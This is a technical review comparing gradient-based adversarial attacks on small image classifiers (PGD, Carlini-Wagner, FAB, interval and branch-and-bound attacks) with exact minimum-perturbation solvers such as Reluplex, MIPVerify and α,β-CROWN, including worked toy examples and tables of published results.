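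The region search took 150 hours for 500 CIFAR-10 images on one graphics card, or 18 minutes per image. Carlini-Wagner took 55 hours and DeepFool took less than a minute. PGD took 18 hours for each radius, so the five radii tested would take 90 hours. A smaller search budget may sometimes be enough, since on one traffic-sign network searching about 15 regions gave almost the final result.

The first layer of the ℓ∞-trained MNIST network helps explain why gradient attacks failed on it. Mądry and colleagues found that this layer used only three of its 32 filters, each with a single non-zero weight. These filters act as brightness thresholds, so a small change to a pixel well below a threshold has no effect. This is a good defence against ℓ∞ attacks limited to 0.3 per pixel. However, an ℓ₂ limit of 1.5 allows an attacker to change six pixels by 0.6 each, which may be enough to cross a threshold.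 The gradient does not reveal this because it is zero for pixels below all the thresholds.

*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) attributes the failure of ℓ₂ attacks to this thresholding. It rejects Li and colleagues' explanation that small gradients were to blame, because gradient attacks seem to work well on the same network under ℓ∞. The region search may have had an advantage because it started from images of other classes, whose pen strokes are already above the thresholds.

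### A first-order attack catches up

The region search's advantage over gradient attacks did not last. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2019) later introduced FAB, the first-order attack from the earlier comparisons. FAB finds the point on its linearised boundary nearest to the original image. On a ReLU network, this is the region problem without the inequalities that keep the solution inside the region. The solution may therefore lie in a different region, where the linear formula is wrong, but computing it takes little more than sorting the pixel values. FAB combines this point with the point on the linearised boundary nearest to its current position. Each time it finds an adversarial example, it moves 10% of the way back to the original image and continues.

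On the ℓ∞-trained MNIST network at a radius of 1.5, FAB with 100 starts left 12.2% accuracy, compared with 25.8% for the region search. FAB needed the restarts to beat the region search, since a single start left 47.0%. FAB's mean perturbation on this network was 1.12, compared with 1.25 for the region search and 1.76 for Carlini-Wagner. On the other five MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, FAB's mean was equal to the region search's or smaller by at most 0.02.

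FAB with 100 starts took about 12 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, roughly 1/90 of the time the region search took in the earlier paper. The region search had shown that established attacks missed errors on these networks, but finding those errors did not require solving each region.

### The interval attack

Two other attacks guide their search with information about many regions at once. *Enhancing Gradient-based Attacks with Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) replaces the gradient at a point with an "interval gradient", the shared slope of two parallel linear functions that bound the network's output everywhere in a box around that point.

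In the earlier ReLU example, with margin 3 − x₁ − 10 · max(0, x₂ − 0.8), the gradient at the origin is (−1, 0). Now take a box that extends 1 in every direction. The unit's input ranges from −1.8 to 0.2, and the tightest pair of parallel lines around the ReLU on this range has slope 0.2/2 = 0.1. The margin then lies between

2 − x₁ − x₂ and 3.8 − x₁ − x₂

The interval gradient is (−1, −1), so following it downhill leads towards the kink, which the ordinary gradient does not point to. A box that extends less than 0.8 would give the ordinary gradient again, while a very large box gives loose bounds and an unreliable slope. The attack enlarges the box until the bounds no longer rule out an error, up to about half the perturbation budget. In the example, the bounds stop ruling out an error when the box extends exactly 1, because the lower bound then reaches zero at the corner (1, 1). After a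 limited number of steps along the interval gradient, the attack runs PGD from the point it has reached.

Wang and colleagues report that, on three adversarially trained MNIST networks, the attack fools an average of 47% more images than PGD within a fixed ℓ∞ radius of 0.3. This figure does not measure a reduction in perturbation size.

| Network | PGD success rate | Carlini-Wagner success rate | Interval attack success rate | Reported relative gain |
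|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers | 39.2% | 42.2% | 56.2% | 43% |
| Five hidden layers | 34.4% | 32.2% | 44.4% | 38% |
| Convolutional (Mądry and colleagues) | 7.2% | 7.3% | 11.6% | 61% |

The average gain is 10.5 percentage points. The 38% also appears to be an error, because an increase from 34.4% to 44.4% is a relative gain of 29%. The reported figure matches the gain over Carlini-Wagner instead. Correcting it lowers the average relative gain to about 45%.

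The largest relative gain comes from the network with the smallest absolute gain, and it depends on a weak PGD baseline. Mądry and colleagues had already reduced their MNIST network's accuracy to 89.3% using PGD with 100 steps and 20 starts, an attack success rate of 10.7%. The interval attack's 11.6% is a relative gain of only about 8% over that rate.

Later attacks also overtook it on the public leaderboard of *mnist challenge* (2017), which closed to entries in 2022. A copy on ecosyste.ms lists 88.42% accuracy under the interval attack, 88.36% under a version of PGD that targets each class in turn, and 88.25% under the gradient-free Square Attack. The best entry lowered accuracy to 88.00%.

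The evidence is stronger for the two fully connected networks, where PGD had the same running time as the interval attack. Twenty interval steps took as long as about 7,200 PGD iterations on the smaller network and 42,000 on the larger. Wang and colleagues do not report how they divided those iterations between random starts, which could affect PGD's result. In a separate test, they chose two images on which PGD had failed and the interval attack had succeeded. PGD found no errors from 100,000 random starts, while the interval attack found errors from more than half of the same number. (The attack also needs the network's weights to compute its bounds, so this does not directly refute the conjecture about attackers who use only gradients.)

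### Branch and bound as an attack

Branch and bound can rule out huge numbers of regions without visiting them. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) describes the basic step, which is to split the problem into two cases, one with a chosen ReLU unit on and one with it off. For each case, the program computes a lower bound on the margin. If the bound is positive, the case contains no errors, and the program discards all of its regions.

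With an ℓ∞ budget of 1.05, the earlier ReLU example needs only one split. With the unit off, the margin cannot fall below 1.95, so the program discards that case. With the unit on, the lowest margin is −0.55, so the network makes an error at that point. A real network needs many splits, and programs that prove robustness usually split the case with the worst bound next. This produces a wide, shallow tree, but an attack has to reach the bottom, where every unit's state is fixed.

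In *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) go down the search tree eight levels at a time. They compute bounds for all 256 resulting cases together on a GPU, then randomly select which cases to continue from, favouring those with the lowest bounds. A mixed-integer solver then searches the most promising cases, keeping the ReLU units that are already fixed.

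The attack also uses PGD's near misses, images that the network still classifies correctly but with a small margin. If a unit has the same state in all of them, the attack can fix the unit in that state. In a separate search, the attack starts from one near miss and lets the solver change only the units whose states differ among the near misses.

Zhang and colleagues tested it on small MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks under ℓ∞. They used only "hard" images, which a verifier could not prove robust but on which AutoAttack and two strong versions of PGD with 500 restarts had failed. They also ran the mixed-integer solver on the same images without this guidance, and gave each method up to an hour per image. Times are averages over successful attacks.

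| Network | Errors found by cheaper attacks | Hard images | Solver alone | Branch and bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST A | 1,576 | 47 | 20 (66 s) | 20 (36 s) |
| MNIST B | 2,271 | 616 | 20 (2,210 s) | 32 (167 s) |
| CIFAR-10 C | 1,664 | 151 | 3 (989 s) | 3 (55 s) |
| CIFAR-10 D | 1,643 | 265 | 1 (867 s) | 1 (96 s) |
| CIFAR-10 E | 2,069 | 914 | 3 (1,852 s) | 6 (108 s) |
| CIFAR-10 F | 4,207 | 1,207 | 9 (938 s) | 26 (66 s) |

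FAB with 50 restarts found no errors on these images, and a longer run of Square Attack found seven. Branch and bound found 88, fewer than 3% of the 3,200 hard images. Because each test set has 10,000 images, this lowered measured accuracy by at most 0.32 percentage points on any network. The other 3,112 hard images remained unresolved, so the result does not show that attacks needing less compute had found nearly every error.

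Much of the attack's success depended on searching around PGD's near misses. On MNIST B, the search guided by bounds found errors on six images by itself and on 31 with this addition. Zhang and colleagues recommend first running attacks that need less compute, then using branch and bound only on the remaining images. They designed the attack for networks small enough for a verifier to handle, not for large vision models.

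## Checking the Carlini-Wagner attack against provably smallest perturbations

In 2017, Carlini and colleagues computed the exact minimum perturbations for a small MNIST network and used them to check the Carlini-Wagner attack. This kind of check shows how far an attack's perturbations are from the minimum, which comparing attacks with one another does not. The 2019 review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* describes the 2017 work as the first serious calculation of exact minimum perturbations.

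### How Reluplex decides whether an error exists

The calculation uses a solver called Reluplex (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017). It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear inequalities, to handle ReLU units.

Each solver call checks whether any input within a given radius of the original gets a chosen wrong class. Under ℓ∞, all the conditions in this check are linear except those for the ReLU units. The linear conditions are that each pixel stays within the radius of its original value, each layer computes weighted sums, and the target class's logit is at least as high as the others.

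The simplex method gives every variable a value, then repairs violated conditions one by one. Reluplex does the same, but represents each ReLU unit by two variables, its input and its output, and temporarily allows their values to violate the ReLU function.

The earlier ReLU example, with margin 3 − x₁ − 10 · max(0, x₂ − 0.8), is small enough to follow by hand. Call the unit's input b = x₂ − 0.8 and its output f, so that the margin is m = 3 − x₁ − 10f. An error requires m ≤ 0. Within an ℓ∞ radius of 1.5 around the origin, the search could go like this:

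1. At the origin, b is −0.8, f is 0 and m is 3, which is too high.
2. Raising f to 0.3 brings m down to 0. But b is still negative, so f ought to be 0.
3. Raising b to 0.3 repairs the unit. This requires x₂ = 1.1, which is within the radius.

All the conditions now hold, so (0, 1.1) is on the decision boundary. Gradient attacks can stop at (3, 0), but Reluplex works backwards from the required output, so it doesn't depend on the slope at the origin.

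If the radius is 0.75, then b is at most −0.05 and the unit must be off. The margin is then at least 2.25, which proves that no error exists. Reluplex derives bounds like these throughout the search, and they often fix a unit's state so that it doesn't have to try both.

Some units violate their ReLU constraints again each time the solver repairs them. After five repairs of the same unit, Reluplex splits the problem into one case with the unit on and one with it off. If every case ends in a contradiction, there is no error within the radius. Katz and colleagues tested the solver on aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLU units, where it often had to split only about a tenth of them.

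### Binary search for the smallest radius

Carlini and colleagues used binary search to turn these yes-or-no answers into a distance. The lower bound is a radius within which no error exists, initially zero. The upper bound is the distance to the nearest known error, initially the size of the Carlini-Wagner perturbation. Reluplex tests the radius halfway between them. If it finds an error, the upper bound drops to that error's distance. If it proves there is none, the lower bound rises to the radius tested. The search stops when the bounds are less than 0.001 apart and returns the upper one.

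In the toy example, if a gradient attack found an adversarial example at distance 3, the first radius to test would be half that distance, 1.5. Reluplex finds an adversarial example at distance 1.1, then proves that none exists within 0.55. Further tests narrow the range around the true ℓ∞ minimum of 1.

Starting from a good attack reduces the number of solver calls. Six calls are enough when the starting perturbation is 0.042, while a starting ℓ₁ perturbation of 7.5 can need 13.

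The proof that a perturbation is the smallest possible relies on Reluplex, which uses floating-point arithmetic for speed. Katz and colleagues concede that rounding errors could in principle make its answers wrong. This matters mainly when Reluplex reports that no adversarial example exists, because that answer can't be checked quickly.

### NP-completeness and running time

Katz and colleagues also proved that this kind of question is NP-complete, which means it is at least as hard as any other problem whose solutions are quick to check.

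Their proof turns a standard logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into a network. The puzzle has yes-or-no variables and a list of conditions, each of which holds if at least one of three entries is true. Every variable becomes an input that is 0 or 1, and every condition becomes a small circuit:

1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

The circuit outputs 1 if any of the three entries is 1, and 0 otherwise. Extra ReLU units keep the inputs close to 0 or 1. The network adds up the circuits' outputs, so with n conditions, an input that produces a total of n solves the puzzle. A method that is fast on every ReLU network would therefore also solve every such puzzle quickly.

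Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found and repaired gaps in this proof. The repaired proof shows that the difficulty lies in choosing which units are on and which are off, since fixing those states leaves only a linear program. The problem is NP-complete even for networks with one hidden layer. Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, proved that it is also NP-complete to decide whether any perturbation within a given radius changes a ReLU classifier's answer, which is exactly the question an attacker asks.

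Approximating the minimum perturbation is also hard. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an estimate of the minimum ℓ₁ perturbation to within a factor of roughly ln n, where n is the number of units in the network.

In the worst case, Reluplex has to consider every on/off pattern. A network with 72 units has 2⁷² of them, and checking a billion per second would take about 150,000 years. Bounds usually rule out most patterns, but running times can still rise steeply. For one input to a collision-avoidance network, Katz and colleagues report that Reluplex took 6 seconds to prove that there was no error within a radius of 0.01, and four hours for a radius of 0.1. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* reports Reluplex's average time per image on a small MNIST network,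 which varied with how the target class was chosen. Adding one layer of 20 units raised the range of averages from 38–360 seconds to 4.7–12.6 hours.

### The experiment and its averages

Carlini and colleagues therefore used a very small network, with three hidden layers of 24 ReLU units, which classified 97% of MNIST digits correctly. They trained a second version on adversarial examples, using Mądry and colleagues' method. For each of ten test images, they targeted all nine wrong classes, which gave 90 runs for each network and norm.

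The comparison used the ℓ∞ and ℓ₁ norms. The Carlini-Wagner attack was designed for ℓ₂, but Reluplex cannot express that norm with linear conditions. The ℓ₁ norm requires the absolute change of every pixel, which can be encoded by writing |z| as max(0, 2z) − z, but this adds 784 ReLU units to the network's 72.

The table covers only the runs that finished.

| Training and norm | Runs finished | Carlini-Wagner: mean size | Minimum: mean size | Average improvement |
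|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, ℓ∞ | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Ordinary, ℓ₁ | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
| Adversarial, ℓ₁ | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

The last column averages the percentage improvements of the individual runs, so it does not match the drop in mean perturbation size, which is about 9% for both networks under ℓ∞. Carlini and colleagues disregard the 34.9% figure because it comes from only six runs.

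More than half of the ℓ∞ runs on the ordinary network timed out. Using the smallest perturbation found before the timeout for any run that timed out gives an average improvement over all 90 runs of 6.0% for the ordinary network and 10.6% for the adversarially trained one. Both figures are lower bounds, since finishing the search could only make the perturbations smaller.

The two sets of averages imply that in the unfinished runs on the ordinary network, the Carlini-Wagner perturbations averaged about 0.078, nearly twice the size in the finished runs. Reluplex had shortened them by only about 2% when time ran out. The 11.6% therefore describes cases close to the decision boundary, and the attack's error on the others could be smaller or larger.

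Carlini and colleagues could not explain why the adversarially trained network was easier to solve. Its larger perturbations should have made the search longer. They suspected that it relied less on the nonlinearity of its ReLU units, but the number of units that switched between the original image and the adversarial one did not differ significantly between the two networks.

### Large errors on single images

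In many runs, the minimum perturbation was 30% or 40% smaller than the one the Carlini-Wagner attack found. If the attack did badly on an image for one target class, it often did badly for the others too. The most extreme example Carlini and colleagues give is an image of a 9 on the adversarially trained network, where the minimum ℓ∞ perturbations were 21% to 47% smaller than those the attack found.

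Because of this clustering, trying every target class and keeping the smallest perturbation would not have removed the attack's error. If all nine perturbations for an image are at least 21% too large, so is the smallest of them. The clustering also makes the averages less certain, because 90 runs on ten images carry much less information than 90 runs on different images. If all nine runs on the image of a 9 finished with improvements averaging 34%, the middle of the reported range, that one image accounts for about a third of the total improvement on its network.

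In the worst cases, Carlini and colleagues found that gradient descent first moved away from the nearest error for most target classes, then settled in a worse local minimum. When they moved the starting point a small step towards the nearest error, descent converged to that error, but random steps did not help significantly.

The gradients were evidently good enough to reach the minimum from a suitable start, so the attack did not need second derivatives for the final approach. It lacked the right initial direction, which random steps rarely find among 784 pixels, just as random starts rarely cross a distant kink. The successful small step helps explain the failure, but it does not provide a better attack because choosing it requires already knowing the smallest perturbation.

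### Are first-order attacks close enough?

Carlini and colleagues conclude that iterative gradient attacks are nearly optimal. They see this as support for Mądry and colleagues' view that first-order attacks are "universal", and for using such attacks in adversarial training. In the finished ℓ∞ runs, no attack of any kind could have improved on Carlini-Wagner by more than about 12% on average.

Errors of this size hardly affect a comparison between the two networks. Reluplex finished on both networks for 35 ℓ∞ cases. In these, adversarial training raised the mean minimum perturbation from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. The mean perturbation found by the Carlini-Wagner attack rose from 0.042 to 0.18, a factor of 4.3. The exact results also show that training had not merely made the attack fail.

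The attack is much less reliable for a single image, and so are comparisons between networks on that image. In 7 of the 35 cases, adversarial training had moved the nearest misclassified input closer, by 12.8% on average. The attack is sometimes off by 40%, so it cannot reliably detect changes that small.

The experiment also gives only weak support to the word "universal" in Mądry and colleagues' conjecture, which was about the highest loss within a perturbation budget, on networks far larger than this one. A network with 72 hidden units has few linear regions by comparison, and ten images are too few to show how common bad local minima are. The experiment tested only one attack, in a norm it was not designed for. Later first-order attacks such as FAB find much smaller perturbations than Carlini-Wagner on some MNIST networks.

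### Later checks on other networks

*Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* repeated the comparison under ℓ∞ on 100 MNIST images, using networks with 20 units in each hidden layer. On the network with two layers in total, the Carlini-Wagner perturbations were on average 4% to 6% larger than Reluplex's minimum, depending on the target class. On the three-layer network, they were 7% to 19% larger. The attack's error may grow with depth, although two networks are too few to establish a trend.

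Marro and Lombardi ran a much larger test with a faster exact solver. They trained nine small networks on each of MNIST and CIFAR-10, with and without adversarial training, and attacked about 2,250 images from each dataset under ℓ∞. The table shows how far the mean perturbation size exceeded the exact minimum, averaged over the nine networks.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | 17.5% | 10.7% |
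| PGD | 11.0% | 19.4% |
| DeepFool | 21.6% | 6.1% |
| FGSM | 44.4% | 31.8% |
| Smallest from seven attacks | 4.1% | 2.2% |

An excess of 17.5% on MNIST means that the smallest perturbation was about 15% smaller than the one the Carlini-Wagner attack found, a somewhat larger error than in the 2017 study. These averages exclude unsolved cases, which made up 12% of cases on MNIST and 16% on CIFAR-10.

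No single attack was the most accurate on both datasets, but taking the smallest perturbation that any of the seven attacks found for each image removed most of the error. Six of the seven were gradient attacks and the other was random noise, and leaving out the noise did not change the MNIST result. This is further evidence that different gradient attacks get stuck on different images, so other first-order methods can find much of what a single attack misses. The combination did worst on an adversarially trained MNIST network, where its perturbations were still 8.8% too large on average.

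## Exact search against PGD: what mixed-integer programming found

The exact distances in Marro and Lombardi's test came from MIPVerify, a solver that Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake presented in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017). It uses mixed-integer programming, a standard method for problems with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. On small MNIST networks, it found minimum perturbations 100 to 1,000 times as fast as Reluplex, the solver Carlini and colleagues had used. This speed made it possible to search around all 10,000 images in a test set and count the errors PGD had missed.

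### One ReLU unit as linear conditions

Let z be the input of a ReLU unit and y its output. Suppose that z must lie between l and u for every image within the radius, with l negative and u positive. Mixed-integer programming adds a variable a, which is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off, and four inequalities:

y ≥ 0

y ≥ z

y ≤ u · a

y ≤ z − l(1 − a)

If a is 0, the third inequality requires y to be at most 0, so y must be 0. The second then requires z to be at most 0, and the fourth holds automatically because z is never below l. If a is 1, the second and fourth inequalities together force y to equal z, and the third holds automatically. The four inequalities therefore reproduce the ReLU exactly, provided a is a whole number.

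Take the earlier ReLU example, with margin 3 − x₁ − 10 · max(0, x₂ − 0.8), and search within an ℓ∞ radius of 1.5 around the origin. The unit's input, x₂ − 0.8, lies between −2.3 and 0.7, so the last two inequalities are

y ≤ 0.7a

y ≤ x₂ − 0.8 + 2.3(1 − a)

An error requires 3 − x₁ − 10y ≤ 0. The solver minimises a variable t that is at least as large as the change to either coordinate, which makes t the ℓ∞ size of the perturbation. The search then goes like this:

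1. The solver lets a take any value from 0 to 1, which leaves an ordinary linear program. At the origin, a = 0.5 would allow y to be 0.35, although its true value is 0. The margin would then be −0.5, so this relaxed problem gives a lower bound of 0 on the distance, which is useless.
2. It sets a to 0. The margin is now 3 − x₁, which is at least 1.5 within the radius, so this case contains no errors.
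3. It sets a to 1. The smallest t that allows an error is 1, at the point (1, 1).

Both cases are complete, so the minimum perturbation has size 1. Unlike Reluplex, the solver can minimise the distance without a binary search over radii. It can also handle ℓ₂ if it accepts quadratic objectives.

### Why the bounds decide the running time

With n undecided units, the solver may have to split the problem into as many as 2ⁿ cases, each with its own linear program. Good values of l and u reduce the splitting, because they make the relaxed problem more accurate. In the example, a smaller search radius gives tighter bounds:

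| Search radius | l | u | Lower bound on the distance before any splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | −2.3 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 1.1 | −1.9 | 0.3 | 0.63 |
| 1.0 | −1.8 | 0.2 | 1.00 (the true minimum) |

At a radius below 0.8, u is negative, so the unit is always off and needs no variable a. A unit that is always off or always on is called stable. The table also shows how a gradient attack can speed up an exact search. If the attack finds a small perturbation in advance, the solver can start from a small radius.

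For units in deeper layers, the solver has to compute l and u. Interval arithmetic does this quickly by adding up the extreme values of the previous layer's units, but it ignores how those values depend on each other. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1, and a later unit's input is max(0, x) + max(0, −x) − 1.5. Each of the first two terms can reach 1, so interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 0.5, which doesn't settle whether the unit can turn on. A linear program accounts for both terms depending on the same x and gives an upper bound of −0.5, which proves that the unit is always off.

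Tjeng and colleagues run interval arithmetic first and use linear programs only for units that it leaves undecided. To measure what each part of their method saved, they removed one at a time and ran the solver on an MNIST network with a budget of 0.1:

| Version of the solver | Mean time per image | Mean number of cases searched | Images that timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 3.5 s | 1.9 | 0% |
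| Linear programs for every bound | 7.8 s | 1.9 | 0% |
| Bounds that hold for all valid images, not just those within the budget | 58 s | 650 | 0.47% |
| The larger of −l and u used as the limit on both sides | 4,598 s | 1,279 | 3.0% |

The third row leaves out about an hour of preparation that the solver does only once. In the last row, most of the time went to computing bounds, since a loose bound in one layer loosens the bounds in the next.

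Running time depends much more on the number of undecided units than on the total number of units. The certified training in the next table lowers a provable upper bound on the worst-case loss. All these networks classify MNIST digits, and the perturbation budget is 0.1.

| Network | Training | ReLU units | Undecided units (mean) | Mean time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional | Certified | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 s |
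| Small convolutional | Adversarial | 4,804 | 546 | 136 s |
| Large convolutional | Certified | 48,064 | 312 | 46 s |
| One hidden layer | Certified, by another method | 500 | 298 | 312 s |

The network with 500 units took the longest. The solver could not rule out any wrong classes for it in advance, whereas it ruled out an average of between six and seven of the nine for the small convolutional network with certified training. Many of the 500-unit network's weights were close to zero. Setting most of them to exactly zero cut the mean time to 70 seconds and raised the ordinary test error only from 4.18% to 4.22%.

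### The errors that PGD missed

The clearest comparison with PGD uses four MNIST networks with the small convolutional design. Tjeng and colleagues attacked each network at the ℓ∞ budget used in its certified training. The solver finished on every image, so its error rates are exact.

An image is attackable if the network classifies it correctly but some change within the budget causes an error. The share of test images that are attackable is the exact error rate minus the ordinary test error.

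| Budget | Test error without an attack | Error under PGD | Exact error | Attackable images that PGD missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |

At a budget of 0.1, 249 images were attackable and PGD missed 27 of them, which raised the network's measured accuracy by only 0.27 percentage points. At a budget of 0.4, PGD missed 976 of 2,285, so the network's measured accuracy under attack was 61% when its true accuracy was 51%.

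The solver found an error on every image where PGD had found one, on these networks and on seven others. On those seven, PGD missed between 3% and 34% of the attackable images that the solver found. The true shares may be higher, because the solver ran out of time on some images for six of the networks. The uncertainty was largest for the 500-unit network, where the exact error could be from 14.36% to 30.81%.

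These results depend on how strong the PGD attack was. Tjeng and colleagues describe running PGD from a single random start per image in their analysis of which images it missed. More starts would probably have found some of the missed errors, as they did on Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network. On other networks, Zhang and colleagues' branch-and-bound attack found few errors that much stronger first-order attacks had missed, though it left most of the hard images unresolved.

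### Misses close to the budget

Tjeng and colleagues used the exact minimum perturbation of each attackable image to see where PGD failed. They grouped the images by the size of this minimum, in steps of 0.01, and calculated PGD's success rate in each group. PGD almost always succeeded when the minimum was small, but its success rate fell sharply on all four networks as the minimum approached the budget.

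Their explanation is that PGD succeeds only if it starts from a point whose gradients lead to an error. If the nearest error is well inside the budget, errors usually fill more of the allowed set, so more starting points lead to one. If the nearest error is only just inside the budget, few starting points may lead to one.

The ReLU example behaves this way. Its nearest error is at an ℓ∞ distance of 1, but with a budget below 3, PGD finds an error only from starting points above the kink. About 12% of random starts are above the kink with a budget of 1.05, 23% with 1.5 and 30% with 2.

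For images with the same minimum perturbation, PGD also did better on networks trained for smaller budgets, as long as the minimum was well below both budgets. Tjeng and colleagues point out that someone could exploit PGD's weakness near the budget by training a network so that many of its minimum perturbations fall just inside the budget. The network would appear to resist PGD but remain vulnerable.

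The pattern also means that an attack can miss many images even if its perturbations are only slightly larger than the minimum. Suppose they are always 11% larger, which was PGD's average excess on MNIST in Marro and Lombardi's test. At a budget of 0.4, the attack would miss only the attackable images whose minimum lies between about 0.36 and 0.4. If 43% of the attackable images were in that band, its miss rate would be 43%. The fixed-budget results don't show how much larger a perturbation PGD would have needed on the images it missed.

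### The cost of an exact answer

For the small convolutional network at a budget of 0.1, checking the whole test set took about ten hours on eight processor cores, about as long as training such a network on one graphics card. Across all 11 networks, the mean time per image ranged from 3.5 seconds to just over five minutes, with a limit of 20 minutes on the main search. The images can be checked in parallel, so more processors would shorten the total time.

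The results also depend heavily on the software that solves the linear programs. When Tjeng and colleagues replaced Gurobi, a commercial package, with the open-source GLPK, the mean time rose from 3.5 to 36 seconds and almost 4% of images timed out. The search then found errors on only 3.50% of images, fewer than PGD's 4.11%, so an exact method with a time limit can be a worse attack than a gradient method.

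### How close several attacks come together

When a gradient attack's upper bound on the minimum perturbation is far from a certificate's lower bound, exact distances can also show which bound is looser. Tjeng and colleagues compared solvers on small MNIST networks, where the best certified lower bound under ℓ∞ was less than half the true minimum. Carlini-Wagner perturbations on networks of this kind were only 4% to 19% larger than the minimum, so most of the gap came from the certificates.

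Marro and Lombardi asked whether a group of attacks could replace the exact solver. They ran seven attacks and kept the smallest perturbation found for each input. The resulting distance was within 1/255 (one brightness level in an 8-bit image) of the exact minimum in 98% of cases on CIFAR-10 and 80% on MNIST.

Most of the accuracy came from three or four attacks. For each group size, the next table shows the combination of attacks whose distances had the closest linear relation to the exact distances. Brendel-Bethge is a gradient attack that starts from a misclassified image and follows the decision boundary towards the original.

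| Attacks combined | MNIST: mean excess | CIFAR-10: mean excess |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.0% (PGD) | 6.1% (DeepFool) |
| 2 | 8.0% (adds Carlini-Wagner) | 4.7% (adds PGD) |
| 3 | 4.7% (adds Brendel-Bethge) | 2.5% (adds Carlini-Wagner) |
| 4 | 4.4% (adds DeepFool) | 2.2% (adds Brendel-Bethge) |
| All 7 | 4.1% | 2.2% |

Running each attack for longer mattered less. With faster settings, the seven attacks together took about eight hours on one desktop computer, and their mean excess was 4.65% on MNIST and 2.04% on CIFAR-10. The experiment with slower settings and the exact solver took about 45,000 core-hours, including test runs, or roughly one core-hour per image per network.

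### Correcting the overestimate

An attack that overestimates the distance can still measure robustness well if the excess is predictable. If an attack always overestimated by 10%, for example, dividing its result by 1.1 would give the exact distance, so the attack would be almost as useful as an exact solver. Marro and Lombardi fitted a straight line that predicts the exact distance from the smallest distance the attacks found. On average, the line accounted for 99.2% of the variation between images on MNIST and 99.7% on CIFAR-10.

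The prediction is less precise than those percentages make it seem. Minimum perturbations vary a lot from image to image, so a line can account for nearly all of that variation and still be several per cent off for a particular image. On the MNIST network where the attacks did worst, the perturbations they found were on average 8.8% larger than the minimum, yet the line still accounted for 98.1% of the variation.

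For a more cautious estimate, they also fitted lines that a chosen share of the exact distances should fall below. A line set at 1% gives a low estimate, since only 1% of the exact distances should be smaller. On images left out of the fitting, the actual share below these lines was between 0.9% and 1.3% in all but one of 36 cases. Lines set at 99% were less reliable. On one adversarially trained MNIST network, only 90% of the exact distances fell below the line.

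The correction does not produce a smaller adversarial perturbation, so the corrected distance is neither an upper nor a lower bound. Fitting the line requires exact distances for some images on the same network, so it cannot be done on networks too large for exact search, where a correction would be most useful. Marro and Lombardi did not test whether a line fitted on a small network also works on a large one.

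The public UG100 dataset contains all the adversarial images from the solver and the attacks. A researcher with a new attack can run it on the same networks and compare its perturbations with the minimum, without repeating the exact search. The dataset can also help researchers study which images cause attacks to fail.

However, the networks in UG100 are small, with about 2,000 to 80,000 weights. Marro and Lombardi spent around four months looking for designs that were reasonably accurate but still allowed the solver to finish. The CIFAR-10 networks classify only 32% to 56% of clean images correctly. On one of them, the solver proved a minimum for just 56% of the images, and the averages leave out the rest. If the attacks overshoot the minimum by more on those missing images, their average excess over all images is larger than reported.

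### What exact solvers can do in 2026

The best current solvers have moved away from general mixed-integer programming. An annual competition tests whether they can determine if any input in a given set makes a network violate some condition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the July 2026 results, in which the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track.

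α,β-CROWN uses branch and bound, but it doesn't solve a linear program for each case. It encloses every undecided ReLU between two straight lines and passes these lines through the network to get a lower bound on the margin. This takes only matrix operations, so a graphics card can process many cases at once. The solver then tightens the bound by gradient ascent, which means that the leading exact solver itself relies on gradients. It keeps mixed-integer programming for smaller networks.

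It also won the year before. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes an addition that discards parts of a case once the bounds have ruled out violations there. Its developers say this can more than halve the running time on some control problems.

The 2026 competition also included SuperSimple, a deliberately basic program. It runs PGD, then tries to prove the condition with two bounding methods in turn, without splitting the problem into cases.

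| Program | Violations found | Conditions proved |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,182 | 1,982 |
| SuperSimple | 1,007 | 544 |

SuperSimple found about 85% as many violations as the winner, despite taking part in fewer sets of tasks, but only 27% as many proofs. Many of the tasks do not involve images, so these figures are weak evidence of PGD's accuracy on image classifiers. But they suggest that an exact solver uses most of its extra computation to prove that no error exists, which no attack can do.

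Some of the tasks use large networks, including CIFAR-100 classifiers with up to 3.8 million weights and VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million. But each task checks only one fixed set of inputs, and some VGG-16 tasks allow changes to only a single pixel. Finding an exact minimum takes more than one such check, and the checks are hardest at radii close to the minimum, because the lowest margin there is near zero and the solver needs very tight bounds to determine its sign.

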